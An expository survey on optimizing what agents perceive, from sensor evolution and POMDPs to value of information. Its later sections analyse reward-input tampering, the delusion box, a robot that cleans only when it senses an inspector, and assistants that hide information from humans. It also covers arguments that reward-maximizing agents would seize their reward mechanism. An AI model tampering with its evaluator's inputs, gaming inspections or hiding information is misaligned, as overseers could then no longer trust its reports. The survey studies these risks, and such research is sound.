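# When an optimizer also chooses what its agent can perceive

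## What it means to optimize an agent's perception

When a robot learns to cross a room, an engineer has usually fixed its camera in place beforehand, and training changes only how the robot drives. But the search that trains the driving can also choose the camera's position, direction and field of view. *Evolving Visually Guided Robots* (Cliff, Husbands and Harvey, 1992) describes an early version of this, done in simulation at the University of Sussex. The robot had two light sensors for eyes. A genetic algorithm (a program that breeds successive populations of designs, favouring those that score well) set the angles of the eyes along with the wiring of the neural network that drove the wheels.

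In this field, an agent is anything that takes in observations and produces actions. Its policy is the rule that chooses the next action based on what it has observed so far. A reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and the evaluator is whatever computes it, such as a line of code, a fitness test, a trained model or a human judge. The optimizer is the process that changes the system to increase the reward, such as gradient descent, reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm or an engineer trying one design after another. In most machine learning, the optimizer changes only the policy. In the second robot, it also changes the observation channel, which is everything between the world and the policy's input: the sensors, their placement and aim, and any filter, attention or memory that selects what gets through.

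### The standard model

The usual mathematical description of an agent that sees only part of its world is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits it to Åström's work of 1965 and to later papers by Smallwood and Sondik (1973) and Kaelbling and colleagues (1998). A POMDP has these parts:

- a set of states s, each a full description of the world at one moment;
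- a set of actions a, and a rule P(s′ | s, a) for how likely each next state is, given the present state and action;
- a set of observations o, and a rule Ω(o | s′, a) for how likely each observation is when action a has led to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a).

The agent has only its record of observations and actions, not the state s, so its policy takes the form π(a_t | o_1, a_1, …, o_t). Solving the POMDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

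For example, *LEAP* (Gökbakan, Caron and Souères, 2026) trains a navigation policy for a four-legged robot that must find a goal across terrain full of pits and moats, using a depth camera that pans and tilts. The state consists of the robot's pose, the camera's angles, the goal's position and the shape of the terrain. An action consists of four numbers: the robot's forward speed and turning rate, and the camera's pan and tilt speeds. The observation is the camera's depth image plus data on the robot's own motion, and the goal appears in it only if the camera faces the goal. The reward depends on where the robot's body is, not on where the camera points.

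Most research on POMDPs takes Ω as given and looks for a good policy π. When Ω can also be chosen, the timing of that choice matters a great deal.

### Three points of choice

The first point at which perception can be optimized is design time, when somebody or something decides which sensors exist. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) gives a small example in which an agent starts on a random square of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. With a sensor on every square, the average trip takes 2.25 steps, which is the best possible. Two sensors do just as well if they sit on the two squares above the goal, because the agent can then go right where there is no sensor and down where there is one, without remembering anything. The mirror image, with both sensors on the bottom row, also works. Every other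 pair lengthens the trip. If both sensors are in the top row, an agent on an unmarked square cannot tell whether it is in the right-hand column and should go down, or in the bottom row and should go right.

The general problem is much harder than the grid suggests. Konsta and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether a given number of distinct observations is enough to keep the expected cost below a given threshold. If the agent must use a fixed rule without memory or randomness, the question becomes decidable but NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method for all cases. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Veiga Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) has since presented methods for restricted versions that handle problems about a thousand times larger and run about a hundred thousand times faster.

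Searches over designs often have two layers. An outer loop proposes a design, such as a set of sensors, an inner loop trains a policy for it, and the trained policy's score becomes the design's score. Newatia, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Design Gym*, write this down for agents' bodies in general, under the name co-design. Let J(e, π) be the expected return of policy π in body e. The best that body e can do is

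J\*(e) = sup over π of J(e, π),

and the best that any body can do is

J\*\* = sup over e of J\*(e).

The paper calls the difference J\*\* − J\*(e) the design gap, the shortfall that no training can close while the body stays the same. Its robotics tasks vary limbs, torsos and fingertips, but the formula also covers sensors, because the definition lets bodies differ in the information that reaches the controller.

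In practice, J\*(e) can't be measured because training every candidate design to its limit takes too much computation. A new design tested with a policy trained for the old one can look worse than it is, so an outer loop may reject a good sensor only because the policy was not fully trained for it. Cliff and colleagues avoided nested loops by encoding each robot's eyes and network in one genotype and evolving them together.

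The second point of choice comes during action, when the hardware is fixed and the agent decides from moment to moment where to point it or what to measure. Researchers call this active perception, and the quadruped with the pan-and-tilt camera is an example. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a review of the field, defines a system as perceiving actively only if it selects an action partly for the visual evidence it expects the action to bring. A camera that sweeps left and right on a timer does not qualify, however many views it collects. The quadruped gets no separate reward for looking around. If it makes a detour to inspect something and returns to the same spot, it has made no net progress and has used up time. A glance therefore increases the reward only by making a better route possible, and that increase is the glance's value of information.

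The third point lies inside the system, after the sensors have delivered their data. Attention, memory and context all select what reaches the part that decides. The quadruped's policy, for example, reads two maps centred on the robot, one fine and one coarse, that are updated with each depth image, rather than the raw images themselves. The weight of old evidence is multiplied by 0.93 per step in the fine map and 0.99 in the coarse one, so it halves in roughly ten and seventy steps respectively. The designers fixed those rates, but the policy determines what enters the maps because it steers the camera. A language-model agent has more freedom if it summarizes or deletes earlier text from its context (the text the model reads before writing more), since it can also choose what to forget.

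### What the agent sees and what the evaluator reads

The evaluator needs data too. Its data, the reward input, may or may not be what the agent sees, and there are three possible arrangements:

- Identical. In a toy problem by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent pushes diamonds into a goal area, and the reward function counts the diamonds that appear there in the agent's own view.
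- Overlapping. One of the Sussex scoring rules multiplied the distance that the robot travelled by the brightness that its eyes recorded. The robot received the brightness but not the distance, and it had touch sensors that the score ignored.
- Separate. Gökbakan and colleagues compute the quadruped's progress from the true terrain and the true position of the goal. The policy never receives either. Facts that are available in training but withheld from the policy are known as privileged information.

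The Sussex experiments give some idea of how much the arrangement matters. The simulated room was a cylinder with black walls and a white floor and ceiling, so a robot that kept away from the walls would mostly see white. Under the overlapping rule, the search produced a robot with wide-angle eyes set well out to the sides. It ran one motor at full speed with the other off, so it spun in a tight circle. Cliff and colleagues then replaced brightness with a term for how close the robot stayed to the centre of the floor, information that was available to the simulator but not to the robot. This time the eyes faced forward, and the robot used them, turning sharply whenever the scene got darker.

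This result supports only limited conclusions, because the populations had only 40 members and ran for few generations, and circling also dominated the early generations under the second rule. It died out there because a robot that circles near a wall scores badly on distance from the centre. Still, under the second rule, unlike the first, a change to the eyes could raise the score only if the robot also moved differently.

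Agents of any kind on the list can also differ in whether their actions can reach the evaluator or its data, and in whether they can sense the evaluator at all. When the Sussex group moved to a physical robot hung from a gantry, a program tracked the robot's position to score it. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) wrote in *Seeing the Light* that this information "should not be available in any way" to the robot's control system. Only software separated the two, since one PC both ran the neural network and kept the score. The separation held because the network received only three patches of the camera image and four touch signals, and could only set wheel speeds. The same layout would be much weaker protection against an agent that can edit files on the machine.

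Separate channels are not necessarily safer, either. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that shares its observations with the reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them to act well. If the reward function has its own sensor, the agent can corrupt that sensor without degrading the observations it acts on. Separation helps when the agent cannot reach the second sensor.

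### Choosing a channel and tampering with one

An agent that turns its head changes its observations. A diamond may drop out of view, and if the reward function reads the same image, the reward may change as well. Everitt and colleagues use this case to show that a changed observation is not by itself tampering, since the robot's designer expected it to turn its head. They write the evaluator's observation as O(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t holds the task-relevant features of the world and Θ_t describes how those features translate into observations. In their definition, the agent tampers if it pushes Θ_t outside the range of variation that the designer intended.

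Choosing a channel means selecting among ways of observing that the designer meant to allow, as the quadruped does when it pans its camera. Observation tampering means changing how observations relate to the world in ways the designer did not mean to allow. Reward-input manipulation is observation tampering that raises the score because the evaluator reads the altered data. Everitt and colleagues use the term RF-input tampering (RF for reward function) for the evaluator's side. The broader term, observation tampering, is also needed because an agent can corrupt its own observations while the evaluator reads other data. In that case, the tampering does not directly raise the score.

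Their diamond world contains a clear case of manipulation. The agent sees only four squares, and by stepping on a certain tile it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to part of a camera lens. The agent gets the highest reward by filling all four squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area without pushing a single diamond. In the extreme case, the agent fully controls what its reward function receives, a setup Ring and Orseau named the delusion box in 2011.

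The taped picture also shows why the definition specifies task-relevant features. The camera still records exactly what is in front of it, but the image no longer depends on the diamonds.

These definitions are weakest where they rely on an "intended range", because designers often have no definite range in mind. In the case of the spinning Sussex robot, the designers had allowed every eye angle that the search could reach, so by the definitions above the search was choosing a channel. But the score was computed from those same eyes, and some settings would have recorded more white than others for identical driving. Any score gained that way looks closer to what Everitt and colleagues call gaming a misspecified reward function than to tampering. The designers had set the range so that the eyes could be built, and a range that is harmless for perception can be too wide when the score also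 depends on the eyes.

### Where the two lines of research began

Research on active perception began before the term existed. Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2016), in *Revisiting Active Perception*, trace it to the team behind Shakey, a mobile robot built at the Stanford Research Institute between 1966 and 1972. J. Martin Tenenbaum, a member of that team, wrote his 1970 dissertation on a vision system in which the computer adjusted the camera's settings to help it recognize objects. A year later, Barrow and Popplestone suggested that a machine might walk round an object, or prod it, to resolve an ambiguity, but they offered no method and the idea went undeveloped for years.

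The field usually cites *Active perception* (Bajcsy, 1988), although a version of its argument had appeared in 1985. The paper treats acquiring data as a control problem, in which the system's current interpretation of a scene should guide what it measures next. A later report, *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics* (Bajcsy, 1989), clarified the word "active". Engineers already used "active sensor" for devices such as radar and sonar, which send out a signal and measure what comes back. Bajcsy instead meant an ordinary camera whose settings the system changes on purpose: "We do not just see, we look." The 2016 history also emphasizes purpose, requiring that an active perceiver have a reason to sense and control at least one of what, how, when and where it senses.

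Research on sensor evolution began in robotics in the 1990s and focused on the design of the sensor hardware itself. The two Sussex studies were among the earliest, and by 2003 the subject had its own symposium in Birmingham. Work on evolved eyes continues, for instance in *What if Eye...?* (2025), which simulates the evolution of vision. Taylor, who spoke at the Birmingham symposium, argued in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems* (2003) that organisms in most artificial evolutionary systems cannot develop any way of interacting with their environment beyond those the model's designer supplied. The first Sussex robot had this limit. Its genotype allowed sixteen values for each of two angles, so evolution could select among 256 possible pairs of eyes but could not add a third eye or an ear.

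## Theory: when a better view helps and when blindness pays

If evolution could have given the Sussex robot an ear without any penalty, the robot's best achievable score could not have fallen, because a robot can always ignore an ear. Decision theorists have proved more generally that, for a single agent with a fixed objective, an extra observation that carries no penalty never lowers the best expected score the agent can achieve. They usually credit the proof to I. J. Good, who published it in 1967, though Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

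### The value of information

Let a stand for an action, x for a possible result of the observation, and U for the score. Without the observation, the agent must choose one action to cover every case, so the best it can expect is

V(without) = max over a of Σ_x P(x) E[U | a, x].

With the observation, it can choose a different action for each result:

V(with) = Σ_x P(x) · max over a of E[U | a, x].

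Howard defined the value of information in 1966 as V(with) − V(without). It can't be negative, because the maximum of an average never exceeds the average of the maxima, which is how Schwarz sums up the proof in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, compares this to tax policy. A government that picks the best tax regime for each American state separately does at least as well, by its own measure, as one that picks a single regime for the whole country. The two do equally well if the same regime is best everywhere. Similarly, an observation is worth nothing if no result would change the agent's action.

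In an invented example, a cleaning robot works in a room that is dirty with probability 0.5. It gets a reward of 1 if the room ends up clean and a penalty of 0.3 if it cleans. A blind robot averages 0.50 if it never cleans and 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 if it always cleans, so always cleaning is its best policy. A robot with a camera can clean only when it sees dirt, which is half the time, so it averages 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. The camera therefore raises the best average score by 0.15.

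If the camera costs c, the optimizer keeps it only if 0.85 − c is greater than 0.70, which means c must be below 0.15. Similarly, the optimizer drops any sensor that is worth less than it costs. But a sensor's worth depends on the other sensors. A second camera with the same view adds nothing to the first, so the optimizer could drop either one without loss, but not both.

A poor sensor can fail to improve the robot's score. If the camera reports the state of the room correctly 80% of the time, the robot's best score is 0.75. At 70% accuracy or below, the best score falls back to 0.70, because a report of "clean" then leaves at least a 30% chance of dirt and the robot does at least as well by cleaning regardless.

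### Ranking sensors for every task at once

These values hold for one set of payoffs. In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) studied when one source of information is at least as good as another whatever the payoffs are. He used "experiment" for any procedure whose result depends on the unknown state of the world. He defined one experiment as more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a statistician can attain with the first any expected loss attainable with the second.

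He showed that this holds whenever someone could imitate the second experiment by adding random noise to the results of the first, without knowing the true state. For example, randomly flipping the perfect camera's report one time in five gives the same data as the 80% camera. In 1951 Blackwell could prove the converse only for problems with two possible states. The general converse followed soon after, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that also covered experiments with infinitely many outcomes. QuantEcon's lecture notes, *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, give another equivalent test, which is that the better signal leaves the decision maker's probabilities more spread out. The probability of dirt is 0 or 1 after a look through the perfect camera, and 0.2 or 0.8 after a look through the 80% camera.

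Many pairs of sensors have no such ranking. Suppose one dirt detector never misses dirt but raises a false alarm in 40% of clean rooms, while another never raises a false alarm but misses 40% of dirty rooms. When the penalty for cleaning is 0.3, the best score is 0.79 with the first detector and 0.71 with the second. When the penalty is 0.7, the second detector wins by 0.59 to 0.51. An outer loop that picks the higher-scoring detector therefore fits the sensor to the reward as well as to the room, and a mistake in the reward can lead it to the wrong sensor.

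### What the theorem assumes

Besides a free sensor, Good's theorem requires that observing not affect anything on which the success of the agent's actions depends, as Ahmed and Salow point out. The agent must also update its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then choose the action with the highest expected utility.

Schwarz gives a simple case in which observing changes the payoff. A reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and prefers the novel for its suspense. A free plot summary would spoil the novel by revealing the villain, so it is rational for the reader to refuse it.

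In Ahmed and Salow's own example, the observer cannot fully identify the evidence. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of sixty directions, and a glance narrows its position only to the true direction and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the observer is left with 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. An observer who considers the three equally likely will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on an even number, and will lose. The same happens at every other odd position, and at every even position the observer buys and loses the equivalent bet on an odd number. Without looking, the observer would have declined both bets.

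The observer would win these bets if they gave most of the probability to the middle position, so the case depends on a particular way of handling blurred evidence. Ahmed and Salow argue that it also depends on the observer not knowing exactly what evidence the glance provided, since someone who knew that the three candidates were 52, 53 and 54 could work out that the hand must be at 53. Philosophers dispute whether people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. It is less controversial that a sensor that would help an ideal reasoner can hurt a machine that misreads it.

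### When the score comes from the camera

So far, the evaluator has had access to the true state of the room. Suppose instead that it uses the robot's camera and gives the reward for a clean room whenever the image shows no dirt. The robot can cover the lens without penalty, the cover stays on, and the image from a covered lens shows no dirt. The table gives the best score with the lens uncovered and with it covered. In the last two rows, the robot can earn another 0.20 by docking at its charger, but it needs a working camera of its own to dock.

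| What the evaluator reads | Lens uncovered | Lens covered |
|---|---|---|
| The room itself | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| The robot's camera | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| The robot's camera, which it also needs for docking | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| A separate camera that the robot can reach | 1.05 | 1.20 |

In the second row, the robot gets the full reward without cleaning anything, and the room is clean only half the time. This is consistent with Good's theorem. The uncovered lens informs the robot but also gives the evaluator evidence of dirt, so observing affects the payoff, just as the plot summary does.

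The docking reward changes the result because a robot with a covered lens cannot dock. When the robot and the evaluator share a camera, honest cleaning scores 1.05 and covering the lens scores 1.00. Cleaning wins only because docking is worth more than the 0.15 that covering the lens would otherwise gain. When the evaluator has a separate camera, the robot can cover that one, leave its own uncovered and collect 1.20. If the robot can't reach the evaluator's camera, its best option is again to clean, for a score of 1.05.

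Giving a robot more information can do the same damage to the task as covering its lens, which removes information. Suppose the robot knows that the room is dirty, an inspector comes half the time, and the evaluator gives full reward for any room that nobody inspects. If the robot can't tell when the inspector is coming, it gets 0.70 by always cleaning and 0.50 by never cleaning, so it cleans. If it can sense the inspector, it cleans only for inspections, which halves the amount of cleaning it does but raises its reward to 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85.

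The robot's and the inspector's observations are both accurate, so no tampering occurs here. The inspector sensor is worth 0.15, the same as the original camera, so an optimizer that selects sensors by score would value them equally.

### Drawing the incentives

In a system with many parts, it is harder to see which facts are worth sensing or changing. A causal influence diagram is one way to find out. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the utilities or rewards it maximizes, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision, called an information link, means the agent knows the fact at the arrow's tail when it decides.

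In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) say that a fact X in such a diagram has value of information if the best attainable utility is higher with an information link from X to the decision than without it. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), called a positive difference an "observation incentive".

The diagram alone can often show whether observing X is useful. If X has no statistical connection to any utility the decision can affect, once the decision and the agent's other observations are held fixed, then observing X is worthless whatever the probabilities and payoffs. *Agent Incentives* also proves that, for a single decision, if a connection remains, some choice of probabilities and payoffs makes X worth observing. For agents that make several decisions, *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in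 Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) applies the test repeatedly, because deleting one useless link can make another useless.

The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a model that predicts university applicants' grades. In its imaginary population, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades. Gender affects neither, so the school is worth observing but gender isn't. An optimal predictor that sees the school will also respond indirectly to race, even if it isn't told anyone's race. It can't do this without access to the school, so withholding an input can prevent a system from responding to facts further back in the causal chain.

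In the cleaning example, both dirt and the inspector's presence have arrows to the score, so both pass the test. The diagram doesn't show whether a sensor helps the agent do the job or avoid it. To tell the two apart, designers need a second score for what they actually want, such as how often the room is clean.

Diagrams also show which variables an agent might benefit from changing. Everitt and colleagues rely on two rules in their work on reward tampering. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if that variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. If every path from an observation to a reward passes through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative.

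When the evaluator checks the room itself, the camera image can affect the score only through what the robot does next. By the second rule, the robot might have a reason to wipe the lens but none to cover it. When the evaluator reads the image instead, an arrow runs directly from the image to the score, and the rule no longer applies. Covering the lens may then raise the score. Whether it does depends on numbers that the diagram leaves out, such as the 0.20 for docking, so Everitt and colleagues use diagrams only to rule incentives out.

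### A model of reward-input manipulation

In the formal model by Everitt and colleagues, the reward function receives the observation O_t = O(S_t; Θ_t) instead of the true state. Because the agent's actions can change Θ_t as well as S_t, there are two routes to the reward:

- through the task: A_1 → S_2 → O_2 → R_2;
- through the appearance: A_1 → Θ_2 → O_2 → R_2.

On the first route, the agent changes the world, and the observation changes as a result. On the second, it changes the observation without doing the task. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a fault in its GPS receiver to appear at its destination while parked somewhere else. Both routes can produce the same observation, so a reward function based only on that observation must give both the same reward. Two proposed solutions are to base rewards on the whole history or on the agent's beliefs. Because the second route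 exists, Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard reinforcement-learning agent "may have" an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward input, meaning that tampering may be a means to more reward.

Tampering does increase reward in the diamond world, where the agent can add fake diamonds to its view. The grid contains only one real diamond, and the honest solution is to move one step up, one step right, then stop. That earns less reward than tampering, because the fakes move with the agent and the reward function counts several of them in the goal area at once. The agent can also undo the tampering, because trying to add a fifth fake removes them all.

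Sharing a view with the reward function therefore only partly restrains the agent from tampering. The restraint is the path O_t → A_t → R_{t+1} in the diagram, and it is stronger the more the agent still needs to see. The cleaning robot needed to see in order to dock, which was reason enough to leave its lens uncovered. In the diamond world, the agent doesn't need an accurate view for its task once the fakes are in place. Giving the reward function its own observation removes the restraint, so the net incentive to tamper grows.

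*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that tampering is optimal under stronger assumptions. The agent has an action, REWIRE, that fixes all its future rewards at more than twice the highest reward the task can give. An optimal agent takes that action even when it only partly observes the world. The result depends mostly on the assumed reward level, since the agent could never earn as much by doing the task honestly. The example of the cleaning robot with a shared camera shows how tampering may no longer be optimal when it has a downside for the agent.

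### The delusion box

The delusion box is an older and more abstract model of the same problem. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history and gives more weight to simpler ones. They put the box between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box, which runs the program on the incoming observation and passes the result to the agent. At first, the box leaves observations unchanged.

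Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ in what they maximize and in how they weight the future:

- The reinforcement-learning agent maximizes a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observation. It programs the box to replace that number with 1.
- The goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and an early success counts for more. It has the box produce the shortest series of observations that would count as success.
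- The prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It has the box produce an easily predictable series, which removes the surprises of the real world.
- The knowledge-seeking agent scores by ruling out possible environments. Its own program can teach it nothing about the world behind the box, so it mostly leaves the box alone.

The first three agents also need to be confident enough that the box exists. For the reinforcement-learning agent, Ring and Orseau calculate a threshold of 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. An agent that expects 0.85 will use the box if it puts the probability that the box exists above about 87%. If it expects only 0.50, the threshold is about 67%. For the goal-seeking agent, the threshold halves with every step that faking success would save. If faking would save three steps, a probability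 above one in eight is enough.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents end up blind to the world because they have to replace what they see. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to overwrite only the reward, so it can leave the rest of its observation intact.

That loss matters in the second half of the paper, where the world can also rewrite or delete the agent's code, so accurate observation becomes valuable again. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged, because its reward stays at 1 for as long as it survives. The reinforcement-learning agent can still watch for danger while using the box, though only to protect its fake reward. A goal-seeking agent can't, so it might look for somewhere safe before using the box, or pursue its real goal instead.

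Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) objects that the arguments are incomplete despite their formal notation. The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent is the most fragile. They claim only that the optimal version of this agent, which already knows the environment, will not use the box consistently. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box cannot produce truly random observations. If it could, an agent that wants unpredictable input would have a reason to switch it on.

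A software demonstration called *AIXIjs* (2017) shows a similar weakness. Its agents explore a grid where a tile next to the starting point emits random noise. Two agents that seek unpredictable observations stop exploring and watch the noise indefinitely. A third agent values each observation by how much it changes the agent's beliefs about the world, so it ignores the tile, which teaches it nothing. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) draws the same distinction in theory. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker chooses actions that make its inputs as unpredictable as possible, so it belongs with the two agents that got stuck.

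### Why a helpful assistant might hide things

All these agents gain by feeding false data to themselves or to an evaluator. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a case without that motive. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. Here, each sees only part of the world. The reward comes from what actually happens, so the assistant can't raise it merely by making things look better. It may still have reasons to limit what the human sees.

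Under their definition, an action interferes with the human's observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human a more informative observation, as ranked by Blackwell's ordering.

The assistant often does best by being open. In one example, it installs cuda, a software package, on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which scores 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, her best choice is not to run it, which scores 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and the average score is 0.5. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the assistant on a human's judgement of its work. Lang and colleagues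 (2024) found that an assistant trained that way can gain by hiding error messages.

Interference can help when the assistant knows something that the human doesn't. In another example, the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions. Only the assistant knows which ones will work with her other software, and it can't tell her, but it can remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible ones. She can then pick any version she sees, without knowing that the list has been filtered. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, every optimal pair of policies includes such interference. They also prove that the assistant never needs to interfere if it has no private information, or if it can freely send the human unlimited messages. In practice, reading messages takes time and people misunderstand them, so the second condition rarely holds in full.

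An assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers in a cluster, both built around ordinary processors. She cares a little about the processor's brand and a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics chips, but the assistant doesn't know her preferences. If it makes one machine look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals her stronger preference, which the assistant can use when it schedules later jobs. She could convey this by choosing the first computer as a prearranged signal, but people rarely work out such codes in advance. Free communication in both directions removes this incentive too.

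The third incentive comes from human error. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong setting is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary only identifies the better setting, so a user who reads the summary expects that setting to be worth 4. Emmons and colleagues model the user as making more mistakes when the options seem closer in value. With one choice of parameters, the user averages about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because the user makes more mistakes when the manual shows that the right setting is worth only 1. The assistant therefore does better to withhold information in this example, even though neither side has private information.

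These results seem to conflict with the theorem that free information never hurts. In the software example, the explanation is what the human knows about the assistant. Removing a version, considered as a single action, leaves her with less information than the full list. But if she knows that the assistant always removes the incompatible versions, she can tell from the shorter list what she could not tell from the full one: which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference a second time, for whole policies instead of single actions, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it. In this form, the theorem extends to two cooperating players, but not to players with competing interests, where shared knowledge can leave everyone worse off.

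The cluster and manual examples count as interference under both definitions. The human doesn't respond optimally to the assistant in either, because she follows her immediate preference in one and makes errors in the other. Good's theorem assumes a decision maker who uses information perfectly, so it doesn't apply to these examples.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated the trade-off. A human chooses among five products, each with one quality that she can see and another that the assistant may see, and the assistant can hide products from her. When the assistant has no private information, each product it hides lowers the average result. When it has more, it does better by hiding more products, up to the point where the human loses too much of her own information. When she chooses almost at random, the assistant does best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to choosing for her. The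 simulation covers one simple game and uses a formula in place of a person, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about real users.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Even if an extra sensor provably can't lower the best achievable score, training may not find the policy that achieves it. The results on tampering have the same limit, because they describe the best policy for a given problem, which a real system may never reach. Ring and Orseau's agents are not computable. They argue that only incomputable agents can be certain to find the best strategy, which makes them useful for studying the limits of agents that can exist. Assistance games are computable but extremely hard to solve in general. Emmons and colleagues note that a good policy that interferes can be harder to find than an honest one in some settings and easier in others.

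Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that theory still gives reason for concern because the computer that stores an agent's rewards is part of the world the agent acts in. Citing earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, they conclude that under mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-term reward takes control of the reward mechanism. They add that a system with no chance to tamper during training would have to work out from its understanding of computers and machine learning that tampering would increase its reward. They expect this obstacle to shrink because AI companies are deliberately building systems that are good at AI research.

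Another gap is that a system trained on a reward may not end up pursuing it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of a video-game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct, but the agent had learned to reach the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. We can't use a theorem about reward maximizers to predict whether such an agent would tamper.

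Even in small grids, where researchers can compute the best policy exactly, that policy may solve a different problem from the one the trained agent faces. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) computes the best policy for agents that have a tampering action alongside their normal task. In two of its settings, the best policy tampers once or twice and still reaches the goal within 12 or 13 steps. Tampering adds 0.012 to the total reward in one setting and 0.048 in the other, and with a small penalty for each use, the best policy no longer tampers. These calculations assume that the agent sees the whole grid, but the trained agent sees only a seven-by-seven window, and the paper does not establish what the best policy would be with that view.

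## Hardware and digital evolution: inputs the designers did not plan

A causal influence diagram contains only the variables its designer drew, and a POMDP contains only the observations its designer listed. A search that builds and tests real hardware is not limited to such a list, so it can use signals that nobody planned for. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an electronic oscillator in which some of the high-scoring circuits turned out to be radio receivers.

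### The evolved radio

An oscillator is a circuit that produces a signal that repeats at a steady rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but large capacitors are difficult to build into a chip. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator with a precise frequency and no capacitors. He had some reason to think this was possible, because Adrian Thompson had already evolved a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without any conventional timing parts. Thompson's circuit occupied a small corner of a programmable chip and seems to have relied on the chip's stray electrical properties.

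Layzell's apparatus, the evolvable motherboard, was a triangular grid of programmable switches with ten transistors plugged into it. A genetic algorithm on a PC proposed settings for the switches, and an interface card applied them in less than a millisecond. The new circuit then had 5 milliseconds to settle before the PC sampled its output 20 times over about 2 milliseconds. The score was

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f > 60 Hz,

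fitness = a if f ≤ 60 Hz.

Here a is the average amplitude of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings, and k is a constant. The target was 25 kHz, so a signal scored well if it was strong, steady and close to that frequency.

Layzell had first rewarded only oscillation. But a network of transistors almost never oscillates by chance, so the search had nothing to build on, and he began to reward amplitude by itself, even if the output was just noise. He had also foreseen a stray signal, the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity, and set the 60 Hz threshold so that the hum wouldn't register as oscillation on the frequency meter.

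Ten of the 20 runs produced circuits that oscillated within 1% of the target frequency, with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating properly. An oscilloscope showed that their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs. The circuits scored well because the waves were steady enough over 2 milliseconds and the frequency meter responded to any signal above 10 millivolts.

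A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current, because otherwise the faint signal drains away. Bird and Layzell found that the metal tracks of the printed circuit board acted as the aerial and led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. A simple check confirmed the high impedance. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close, stayed high while the person remained there, and fell if the person made contact with earth.

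This is good evidence that the circuits had an aerial and could respond to electric fields. The evidence about the source of the signal is weaker. Bird and Layzell write only that it "seems" some circuits had amplified radio signals, and they do not report switching off the PCs to see whether the output changed.

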